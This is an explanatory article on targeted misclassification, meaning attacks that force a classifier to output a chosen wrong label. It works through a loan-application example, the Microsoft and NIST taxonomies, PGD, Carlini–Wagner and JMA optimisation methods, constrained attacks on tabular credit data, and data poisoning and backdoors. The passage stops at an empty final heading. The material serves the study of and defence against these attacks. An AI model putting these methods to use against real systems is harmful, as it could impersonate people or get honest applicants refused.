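# Targeted misclassification: forcing a classifier to a chosen label, and its use against individuals and groups

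## What does it mean to force a classifier to a chosen label?

Targeted misclassification is an attack on a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. The attacker picks one wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier gives that label. Classifiers filter spam, detect malicious software, match faces to names and screen applications. A chosen wrong label can therefore let a stranger in under someone else's name or get an honest application refused.

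Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that changing a few words could get an email past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for a person to notice could mislead deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. In one of their examples, a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a vehicle as an ostrich, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*.

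### Scores, regions and the size of a change

Consider a system that marks each application "approve", "review" or "refuse", where "review" sends the file to a human officer. The input x is a list of numbers: income, years in the present job and so on. For every label k the model computes a score s(x, k), and its output f(x) is the label with the highest score:

f(x) = arg max over k of s(x, k)

Suppose an application scores 0.20 for "approve", 0.35 for "review" and 0.45 for "refuse". The system refuses it because "refuse" has the highest score. All the applications that get "refuse" make up that label's decision region. The three labels' regions together cover every possible application, and they meet where the two highest scores tie.

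The source label y is the correct label for the input x. The target label t is the different label that the attacker wants the classifier to output. The attacker replaces x with x' = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation.

Measures of the size of δ include the largest change to any single number in the list (the ℓ∞ norm), the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), and the straight-line distance between x and x' (ℓ2). Biggio and Roli write the limit as d(x, x') ≤ d_max and add a lower and an upper bound for every feature. If both bounds equal a feature's current value, the attacker cannot change that feature. In the running example, this would suit a credit record that comes from an outside agency.

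A small limit on changes to the input usually serves as a proxy for the requirement that a human notice nothing odd. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker would more sensibly use that allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label. They call the belief that attackers want the smallest change that works the main misconception about such attacks.

### Any wrong label, or one

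An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label:

f(x') ≠ y

A targeted attack has a stricter condition:

f(x') = t

An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves the input anywhere outside the region of y, while a targeted attack must move it into the region of t. Since t differs from y, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse need not hold when there are three or more labels. Suppose a perturbation changes the scores of the refused application above to 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40, so that its label becomes "review". An attacker who wanted any change has succeeded, but one who wanted approval has failed and has also brought the altered file to a human officer's attention. Biggio and Roli illustrate the same difference with three coloured classes of points. The untargeted attack pushes a blue point into the red class because red is nearest, while the targeted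 attack has to push it towards the green class.

Targeted and untargeted misclassification are the same when a classifier has only two labels. If the system had no "review" label, any input that avoided "refuse" would be labeled "approve". *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that the distinction usually concerns classifiers with more than two labels.

With two labels, an attacker can still choose the direction of the error, such as getting a bad applicant approved or a good one refused. Defenders may care about only one direction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as benign. The opposite error would still matter to a firm whose honest program was labeled malware. An older security vocabulary covers both directions. In *Security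 Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), passing off malicious samples as legitimate is an integrity violation, and availability violations can include making legitimate samples look malicious.

*COPYCAT* (2019), a paper on malware detection, defines the untargeted condition as a change from the classifier's original output, f(x') ≠ f(x), rather than a difference from the correct label y. The two conditions are equivalent when the classifier labels the original input correctly. When it doesn't, the unmodified input already satisfies f(x') ≠ y, so researchers using that condition would count a success without any attack.

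### Where the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

An attacker can alter either the input to a trained model or the data the model learns from. Altering the input is usually called evasion. The name suits spam that gets past a filter, but it fits less well when someone alters an honest person's application so that it is refused. Altering the training data is called data poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides data poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning increases the model's errors in general. Targeted poisoning makes the model err on specific inputs, which the attacker leaves unaltered. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give a chosen label whenever an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger.

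The other basic division is how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Definitions vary slightly. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, treat full access to the model's parameters as white-box. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also require knowledge of the training data, and they call everything between the two grey-box.

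Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a bank's or an employer's model, but researchers study this case because it shows the worst that could happen. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "black-box" attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it learned from and which changes could matter. A rejected applicant, for example, knows what the form asked. With similar data, an attacker can train a surrogate model, attack it at leisure, and hope that the altered input transfers to the real model.

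### Three routes to a victim

The definitions so far cover the input and the label, but not who is harmed. A wrong label may harm the person whose input the attacker altered, or someone who had no contact with the system. This harm can happen in three ways.

If a classifier's labels are identities, as in face recognition, an attacker can alter their own input so that the classifier labels it as the victim's. The source label is the attacker's name and the target label is the victim's. Whatever the attacker does next may be recorded as the victim's actions. Impersonation needs a targeted attack because being mistaken for an arbitrary person would not give the attacker access to a particular victim's account.

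An attacker can also alter the victim's input. In the running example, x is now a good application, y is "approve" and t is "refuse". The main obstacle is getting access to the file between the applicant and the classifier, as a dishonest intermediary or clerk could. The choice of label may matter less than it does in impersonation. If the attacker only wants to deny the applicant a quick approval, "review" works as well as "refuse", so an untargeted attack is enough.

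The attacker can instead alter the model through its training data, so that it misclassifies the victim's application even though nobody has tampered with the application itself. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft guide for security reviews, describes an attack in which someone submits a piece of antivirus software to a malware detector's training data as malware. The detector learns to flag the software, and client machines stop using it. This harms the firm that makes the software, although its program is unchanged. Poisoning the training data can also harm a whole group, if it raises the error rate for one kind of applicant and barely changes it for the rest.

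According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs, because the trigger has to be present when the model classifies the input. A backdoor suits an attacker who wants their own applications approved, since they can add the trigger themselves. To use one against somebody else, they must get the trigger into the victim's application or choose a trigger that it already contains.

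### Two meanings of "targeted"

In work on altered inputs, "targeted" nearly always means that the attacker chooses the label, but in work on poisoning it often means that the attacker chooses which inputs the model misclassifies. Cinà and colleagues, for example, define targeted poisoning as causing errors on a specific set of samples, without specifying which wrong label those samples get.

The poisoning sense of "targeted" comes from the older security literature. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* describes attacks as ranging from targeted to indiscriminate, and its example of a targeted attack is one that gets a single spam email through. This vocabulary had no term for the choice of label until *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced "error specificity" for which label the attacker wants the misclassified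 samples to get. It kept "attack specificity" for which samples the attacker wants misclassified. Biggio and Roli use both terms, and in a footnote they avoid calling chosen-label attacks "targeted" because it causes confusion. Most later work on altered inputs has not followed them.

The two choices are independent, as the application system shows. An attacker may want one named applicant refused, which fixes both the victim and the label. They may want that applicant to get anything but approval, which fixes only the victim. A backdoor that approves every application with a certain mark fixes only the label. An attacker who just wants to make the system useless fixes neither. Using "target" for the label and "victim" for the person avoids confusion, though it means translating the terms in some of the poisoning literature.

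### How Microsoft and NIST classify the attacks

Official documents use "targeted" in both senses. Vassilev and colleagues call an altered input targeted if the attacker chooses the class the model assigns to it, and a few pages later they define targeted poisoning as a change in the model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples. Microsoft's guide uses the word in the same two ways, and it also rates the severity of attacks and compares them with familiar kinds of computer attack.

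| What the attacker does | Marshall and colleagues: name and severity | Their comparison | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an input to get a chosen label | Targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification: both Critical | Remote elevation of privilege | Targeted evasion, an integrity violation |
| Alters an input to get any wrong label | Random misclassification: Important | Non-persistent denial of service | Untargeted evasion, an integrity violation |
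| Poisons training data to cause errors on chosen samples | Targeted data poisoning: Critical | Trojaned host | Targeted poisoning, an integrity violation |
| Poisons training data to spoil the model in general | Indiscriminate data poisoning: Important | Authenticated denial of service | Availability poisoning, an availability breakdown |

Microsoft has two entries for a chosen label, and Papernot and colleagues make the same distinction. They list four goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, misclassification, targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification. In their terms, a targeted attack may start from nothing in particular and produce, for example, a pattern of speckles that the network classifies as a digit, or a page of gibberish that the application system approves. A source/target attack starts from a real input with its own correct label, such as a genuine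 application that the attacker then doctors. Most other authors call both kinds of attack targeted.

The ratings follow how much control the attacker has over the system. Marshall and colleagues justify the parallel with elevation of privilege, in which an intruder gains powers they should not have, by saying that the "attacker is now in control of your model". They compare random misclassification and attacks that only lower the classifier's confidence to denial of service, in which a system stops being useful for a while, and rate both Important. Ranking attacks by control is reasonable for a software company, but it is a poor guide to the injury. An applicant who deserved approval and got "refuse" is harmed just as much if the attacker would have accepted "review" instead.

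NIST does not rate attacks by severity. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They don't recommend how much risk to accept because that depends on how the model is used. Their scheme groups attacks that force a chosen label with attacks that produce a random one. A draft successor by Hamin (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, appeared on 9 November 2026. It focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, and NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December.

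Microsoft has also since stopped considering whether the attacker chose the label when it rates severity. A companion to the 2019 guide, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), describes the threats without rating them and refers readers to a newer scale, which Microsoft announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). On that scale, poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users and Low if they affect only the attacker. An altered input is Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user having to do anything. Impersonating someone to get into their account would seem to qualify. An altered input that only changes the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately. Read literally, that category would include a sabotaged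 application, even if the applicant lost a job over it.

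## How does an attacker compute an input that gets the chosen label?

An attacker who wants a particular label looks for the smallest change that moves the input into that label's decision region. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the problem like this:

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that f(x + δ) = t and x + δ is a valid input

D is whichever measure of size the attacker uses. In a valid image, for instance, every pixel is between 0 (off) and 1 (full brightness). The condition f(x + δ) = t is the hardest to work with because most small changes to the input leave the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. Practical attacks therefore use the scores that determine the label, which change gradually as the input changes.

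### A worked example with three labels

Suppose the application system uses only two numbers, x = (x1, x2), and each score is a weighted sum s = w·x. The weights are (2, 1) for "approve", (1, 2) for "review" and (−1, 1) for "refuse". A saboteur wants the system to refuse a good application with x = (2, 1). The application scores 5, 4 and −1, so the system approves it.

| Point | "approve" | "review" | "refuse" | Highest score | Distance from (2, 1) |
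|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | −1 | "approve" | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | "approve" and "review" tie | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | "review" | 2.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tie | 2.24 |

"Review" is the closer target. It ties with "approve", the current label, where x1 = x2, and the nearest such point is 0.71 from the input. To get "refuse", the attacker must make it outscore both other labels. It ties with or beats "approve" when x1 ≤ 0, and "review" when 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (0, 0), at a distance of √5, or about 2.24, and a slight step beyond it makes "refuse" the top-scoring label. An attacker who compared "refuse" only with "approve" would calculate a distance of 2.0, to (0, 1), but "review" wins there with a score of 2.

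In general, a targeted attack must make the chosen label score higher than every other label, and the hardest one to beat may not be the input's current label. An attack that follows the shortest path can also appear to be failing until the very end. On the straight line from (2, 1) to (0, 0), for example, "approve" has the highest score all the way.

### Following the gradient

With weighted sums, the boundaries between labels are straight lines and the attacker can solve for the nearest point exactly. A deep network has thousands of inputs and curved boundaries, so the attacker searches in small steps, using gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the quantity rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights while the data stay fixed, whereas an attack holds the weights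 fixed and adjusts the input.

The attacker needs a single quantity to minimize, usually the cross-entropy loss for the target label. The model turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is −log p(t), where p(t) is the target's probability. The loss falls toward zero as p(t) rises toward 1.

Targeted projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

x(i+1) = Π[ x(i) − α · sign(∇loss(x(i), t)) ]

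The attacker computes the gradient ∇loss at the current input and uses only the sign of each entry to move the corresponding feature by a small step α in the direction that reduces the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any feature that has moved more than the budget ε from its original value, and clips any that has left its valid range. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε instead.

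*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the untargeted version, which has a plus sign instead of a minus sign and the correct label y instead of t, so it moves the input away from the correct label.

In the worked example, lowering either number always reduces the loss for "refuse", so each step subtracts α from both. With α = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, the attack stops after three steps at (0.5, −0.5), where the label is still "approve". With ε = 2.5, the fifth step reaches (−0.5, −1.5) and the system refuses the application. PGD therefore tests whether this search succeeds within a given budget. It doesn't look for the smallest change, which was the problem at the start of this section.

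### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner went back to the smallest change. Their aim in 2016 was to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had reportedly cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried against it. They replaced the awkward condition on the label with a second term in the quantity to minimise:

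minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x') = max( [highest score among labels other than t] − s(x', t), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second, g, is the gap between the strongest rival and the target. In the worked example with "refuse" as the target, the gap is 6 at (2, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). At (0, 1), "refuse" scores as high as "approve", but the gap is still 1 because the strongest rival there is "review".

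Once the target label's lead reaches the constant κ, the attacker gains nothing by widening it. At κ = 0, a tie is enough. A larger κ produces an input that the model misclassifies with more confidence, and Carlini and Wagner used such inputs to fool models other than the one they had attacked.

The constant c sets how much weight the label term gets relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the total is lowest when the input barely changes, and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the first steps of the search move toward the chosen label regardless of how much they alter the input. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. They keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by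 writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value.

They compared seven candidates for the second term and judged cross-entropy, the most common suggestion until then, to be the worst. In their results for randomly chosen target digits, however, cross-entropy reached the target every time, while three other candidates succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Its average change was 4.35, against 3.47 for the score gap. They attribute the poor performance to a slope that is tiny near the original image and steep near the boundary, so that no single c suits the whole path. That explanation is convincing for objectives built on the target's probability itself, but less so for cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm of that probability. At (2, 1) in the worked example, the probability of "refuse" has a slope of about 0.005, while the cross-entropy loss has a slope of about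 2.7.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the shortest distance to the target region. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, and none reached 100% on its measure of optimality. The distance an attack finds is an upper limit, and the target region may be nearer.

### What JMA changes

An attack that uses only the scores of the target and its strongest rival can take an indirect path. Suppose the saboteur follows the gradient of the gap from (2, 1). "Approve" is the strongest rival, so the path runs straight left to (1, 1). There "review" becomes the strongest rival, and the path bends and enters the "refuse" region at (−0.2, 0.4), 2.28 from the start. The ‖δ‖² term would eventually pull the solution back towards (0, 0), but that takes more steps. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticise the Carlini–Wagner attack for this in *JMA*, arguing that working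 on only two scores at a time often makes the search greedy and long.

Their alternative, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, takes all the scores together and measures how much the input must change to move them. The model's scores for an input can be treated as a point in a space where the target label occupies a region. The point in that region nearest to the current scores may require a large change to the input, because some scores respond strongly to small input changes and others hardly at all.

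Suppose a system scores "approve" at 6 and "refuse" at 4. One input feature changes the "approve" score by 10 per unit, and another changes the "refuse" score by 1 per unit. In the space of scores, the nearest tie is at 5 and 5, but reaching it requires changing the input by about 1.0, nearly all of it to raise "refuse". Lowering "approve" by 1.98 and raising "refuse" by 0.02 also produces a tie, and although this changes the scores more, it changes the input by only about 0.2.

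The Jacobian J is the table of all these sensitivities, with one row per score and one column per input feature. Tondi and colleagues first find the smallest input change that moves the scores by a given displacement d, on the assumption that the scores respond linearly:

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, with ‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

The expression on the right is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to changes in some directions than in others. The attacker then chooses the d that minimises this distance while putting the target ahead of every rival, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers. In the three-label example the scores are linear, so the same reasoning gives (0, 0) at once. In a deep network the linear assumption holds only near the input. If the full step doesn't produce the target label, the attacker takes a small step in the same direction and recomputes J. If it does,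 they search back towards the original input for a smaller change that also works.

JMA's advantage depends on how the classifier turns its outputs into a label. On an ordinary traffic-sign classifier, JMA had a higher attack success rate than Carlini–Wagner and needed fewer iterations, but it altered the images more. For targeted attacks, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate as counting only inputs that get the chosen label. JMA's advantage was much clearer on classifiers that give each label a codeword and pick the label whose codeword is closest to the outputs. Attacking these classifiers requires changing many outputs together. On a traffic-sign classifier of this kind, JMA reached 98% success in about 29 iterations. Carlini–Wagner reached about 30% with changes of similar size, and an attack designed for such codes reached 93% but took over a thousand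 iterations.

### Loan files and other records

Nudging a pixel gives another picture. Nudging a field in a loan file may give a file that could not exist. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, examined data from the US lender Lending Club and found 19 fields that an attacker cannot change, 94 limits on single values and 10 rules that link fields. One rule ties the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

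I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Such rules remove part, and sometimes all, of the target region. In the worked example, an application can be labelled "refuse" only if x1 is at or below 0. If x1 is fixed at 2, no value of x2 will get the application refused, though raising x2 by 1 still brings it to a tie with "review". If x2 is fixed instead, the attacker can still reach "refuse", but the distance rises from 2.24 to 2.5.

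The easiest rule to handle is that some fields must stay fixed. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that predict whether a Lending Club borrower will repay, with "fully paid" as the target label. The attack sets the gradient to zero for every field an applicant couldn't plausibly manipulate, so it can change only income, debt-to-income ratio, two figures for revolving credit, the loan's purpose and the postcode. PGD then takes 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1, on fields scaled from 0 to 1. The effect is modest. A logistic regression model predicted about 15,950 defaults after the attack, down from about 17,230. Even this may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the procedure doesn't make the debt-to-income ratio agree with the altered income.

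Rules that link fields are harder to satisfy. One method adds a penalty for breaking them to the quantity the attack optimises. If two amounts must be equal, the penalty is the difference between them. Another method repairs the record after each step, for instance by recalculating the instalment from the new loan amount. Ben-Tov and colleagues also handle different kinds of field by scaling each step to the field's range, rounding values that must be whole numbers, and changing a category such as marital status only from one valid option to another. They learn the linking rules from the data, then use a logic solver to adjust the altered record until it obeys them.

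Some models have no useful gradient. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so its score stays flat and then jumps as the input changes. Simonetto and colleagues use a genetic search instead. It starts with many copies of the record, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those that do best on three measures: the model's score, the size of the change and the rules broken. When the attacker wants one label among several, the first measure becomes 1 − p(t). The search requires the model's scores but not access to its inner workings.

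They tested these methods on loan applications that the model had rejected, with "accepted" as the target. Plain PGD changed the label in 22% of cases, but none of the altered files satisfied the rules. PGD with penalties and repairs produced valid, accepted files for 9.85% of the applications. The genetic search produced them for 97.48% against a neural network and 41.51% against a random forest. These rates are far above the effect Niewzwaag and colleagues found on data from the same lender. But the models, budgets and lists of changeable fields all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the search method alone.

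The gradient attack was weak partly because of its design. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) adapt the step size to progress and repair the record at every step. They use the slower genetic search only where the gradient attack fails. Before the attack, five neural networks correctly rejected 66% to 70% of the bad loans in the test. Afterwards, four rejected under 8% and the fifth rejected 54%. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied the same attacks to a newer family of models for tables.

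Researchers disagree about whether the rules protect a model. Earlier work reported success rates of at most 60% when altered records had to obey rules learned from the data, and concluded that such rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with rules of the same type, which suggests that the earlier attack was weak. Many studies still leave rules out. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 33 of 53 studies took account of fields that cannot change, and only 13 also covered both valid formats and links between fields. Success rates from the others may be inflated by records that no applicant could submit. But *TabularBench* (2024) found that leaving out the rules makes models look more robust than they are.

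### Changing one classifier's answer and not another's

A lender may run a fraud check on the same file. This second classifier acts like one more rule that the record must satisfy. Suppose it flags any application with x2 below 0.5. The check would then flag the saboteur's previous best point, (0, 0). The nearest point that gets "refuse" and passes the check is (−0.25, 0.5), at a distance of 2.30 instead of 2.24.

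*Attack Some while Protecting Others* (Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for classifiers with two labels, where the only wrong label is the chosen one. When the classifiers are weighted sums, the attacker can write one condition for each answer to change or keep. If D is the total or the largest change, the result is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. For deep networks, the attack combines the classifiers' losses. It raises the loss measured against the correct label for the classifiers it should fool, and the loss measured against the wrong label for the protected ones, which pushes the protected ones towards the correct label.

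Without that protection, an attack on one network can also reduce the accuracy of others. Belavadi and colleagues trained separate networks to judge gender, age, glasses and attractiveness from photographs of celebrities. A PGD attack on the gender network cut its accuracy from 94% to 4%, but also cut the age network's from 86% to 64%. When they protected the age and glasses networks, the gender network's accuracy fell only to 17%, and the age network's rose to 92%. The protected attack was therefore somewhat weaker, and it also corrected some of the age network's mistakes. To keep all of the age network's answers the same, an attacker would have to use its current outputs as targets instead of the correct labels.

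How far this can go depends on how much the classifiers have in common. An attack on one has no side effects on the others if they rely on entirely separate features, but always affects them if they are strictly coupled. The same problem arises in a single network that performs several tasks. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that degrades one task while preserving the others by adjusting the weight of each during the search. In that paper, "targeted" refers to the task under attack, not to a chosen label.

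Tondi and colleagues ran a stricter test on a network that decides which of 20 kinds of object appear in a photograph. They counted an attack as successful only if all 20 answers matched the ones the attacker chose. JMA succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker tried to reverse five answers, nearly 90% of the time for ten, and 26% of the time for all 20. A version of Carlini–Wagner adapted to several labels never succeeded at reversing all 20.

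## How much harder is a chosen label than any wrong label, and which labels are easiest to reach?

Forcing a chosen label takes a larger change than forcing any wrong label, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label can stop at the nearest one. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on images up to 400 pixels wide and found a modest difference. Measured as straight-line distance, the change needed for a chosen label was on average about 1.5 to 2 times the change needed for any wrong label. For the hardest label, it was about 1.7 to 2.5 times.

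How much harder a chosen label is to reach depends a good deal on the label, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures. They attack every wrong label and report the easiest as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. For the average case, they pick the target label at random. The best case is close to an untargeted attack, which they describe as a faster but often less accurate way to find the nearest wrong label.

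On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, their attack needed an average distance of 0.17 for the easiest wrong label, 0.33 in the average case and 0.51 for the hardest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, it needed 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the one the network ranked least likely. The hardest label was three times as far away as the easiest on CIFAR-10 and about seven times as far on ImageNet. This makes sense because a longer list gives an untargeted attacker more nearby labels to choose from but doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular one. The 2026 tests used between 10 and 30 labels, so they may understate the gap for a classifier with thousands.

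### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether the gap widens or narrows as inputs get larger. To vary the size without changing the subject matter, they took three sets of high-resolution pictures and shrank each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 has 30 kinds of dish, and ResynthDB has AI-generated pictures labelled by which of ten programs made them. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so the inputs ranged from 12,288 numbers to 480,000.

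For every set and size, they trained four network designs under four defence settings, 192 networks in all. One setting had no defence, and another used adversarial training, which means training the network further on attacked pictures. The other two cleaned each picture before classifying it, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network.

The researchers used PGD, with the limit on the size of the change set too high to constrain the attack, and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. They measured the change by mean squared error (MSE), the squared change averaged over all the numbers in the picture. For each network, they found the MSE within which 90% of attacks succeeded. They then took the most robust network at each size and repeated the attack with each label in turn as the target. The table gives the MSE for a chosen label divided by the MSE for any wrong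 label.

| Pictures | Target label | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

These ratios are smaller when measured as distance, because MSE squares the differences. A ratio of 2.25 in MSE is 1.5 in distance, and 6.25 is 2.5. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the typical change to a 400-pixel VegSeed picture was about 1.7 steps for any wrong label and 2.5 for a chosen one. For a 64-pixel picture, the figures were 6.6 and 13. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested every pair of source and target labels and found none that was impossible to achieve in practice.

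The ratio fell as image size increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was higher at the largest size than at the smallest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise, because the changes at that size are tiny. Differences between networks could also explain it, because the most robust network on ResynthDB was one design at the two smaller sizes, another at 256 pixels and a third at 400, and the third shrinks every picture to 224 pixels before classifying it. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, since the same design and defence were most robust at every size. There the average ratio fell with each increase in size, although the ratio for the hardest label rose slightly at the largest. All the ratios may be a little too high, because the researchers tuned the attack's step size for untargeted attacks but fixed it for targeted ones.

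Larger pictures are easier to attack only in the sense that each pixel needs to change less. The straight-line distance over the whole picture grew, on VegSeed from about 2.9 to 4.6 for any wrong label and from 5.6 to 6.8 for a chosen one. The change per pixel is probably the better guide to what a person would notice in a photograph, but it has no obvious counterpart in a loan application, which has a fixed number of fields, typically dozens rather than hundreds of thousands. These results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to get an application refused rather than merely sent for review.

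### A theorem about large inputs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the relative cost of choosing the label disappears as inputs grow. Suppose every label's decision region fills at least a share V0 of all possible inputs, and V0 stays the same as n, the count of numbers in the input, increases. If an MSE of γ is enough to guarantee an untargeted attack, then a targeted attack needs at most γ multiplied by

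(1 + √( ln(1/V0) / (πnγ) ))²

The proof treats each input as a point in an n-dimensional cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. It relies on a property called concentration of measure. If a set of points fills at least half the cube, the share of the cube farther than ε from that set is at most e^(−πε²), for any n. At a distance of 2, that share is at most about 3.5 millionths. This distance is very short compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is nearly 700 for a 400-by-400-pixel color picture.

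This is enough for an untargeted attack, because the correct label's region usually fills less than half the cube. The other regions together then fill more than half, and almost every point is close to one of them. For a targeted attack, the single target region may be much smaller than half the cube, so the proof first widens it by a margin ε0 until it fills half.

The margin cannot be very large. If the widened region still filled less than half the cube, the points outside it would fill more than half, and the original region would lie at least ε0 away from all of them. By the same property its share could then be no more than e^(−πε0²). A region with a larger share than that must therefore reach half after widening, which gives

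ε0 = √( ln(1/V0) / π )

If V0 is 1/1000, the margin is about 1.48 for a picture of any size. An MSE of γ corresponds to a distance of √(nγ), which grows with n, so the fixed margin matters less for larger pictures. With γ = 0.00001, that distance is 0.35 for a colour picture 64 pixels on a side and 2.19 for one 400 pixels on a side. The formula gives ratios of about 27 and 2.8, respectively. The last line of the published proof doubles the added term, which would make the ratios 89 and 5.5, but the step before it requires only the undoubled term. Both versions approach 1 as n grows.

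### Do real pictures meet the conditions?

The guarantee covers at least a fraction 1 − U·e^(−πnγ) of a class's pictures, where U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the pictures were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1. With γ = 0.00001, the guarantee would then cover about a third of them at 64 pixels and practically all of them at 400.

Real pictures are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this by fitting a box around each class. Each box had to have as many dimensions as the pictures, so they used smaller pictures, from 32 to 96 pixels, and made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise varying the originals. They express a box's volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means the box fills a smaller share of the cube. The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96.

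If a class fits in a box that small, U is at least e^(λn), and the guarantee is empty unless πγ is greater than λ. At 32 pixels, γ would have to exceed 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel by half its full range. At 96 pixels, it would have to exceed 0.93, which is close to changing every pixel from black to white. The attacks in the experiments typically needed a γ between 0.000001 and 0.0001. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accept that their data violate the assumptions behind all theorems of this kind, including their own, and that theory alone can't establish whether real classifiers must be vulnerable.

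The condition on region sizes is also doubtful. They assume that an accurate classifier has to give each label a fair share of the cube, but they did not measure the shares. If real pictures take up a tiny part of the cube, a classifier can label all of them correctly and label the rest in any way. Most of the rest looks like noise, but the classifier still has to give it a label. Carlini and Wagner's network for handwritten digits, for example, labelled an all-black picture "1" and an all-white one "8".

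If VegSeed's 15 regions were equal in size, the formula and the measured MSE for any wrong label would imply a ratio of at most 1.75 at 64 pixels and 1.45 at 400. The measured ratios were higher, at 3.82 and 2.25, though they fall with size as the theorem predicts. The experiments are thus better evidence than the theorem that, on large pictures, a chosen label is little harder to reach than any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the reason is the geometry of large inputs, the distribution of real pictures or the design of neural networks.

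### Why some labels are harder to reach

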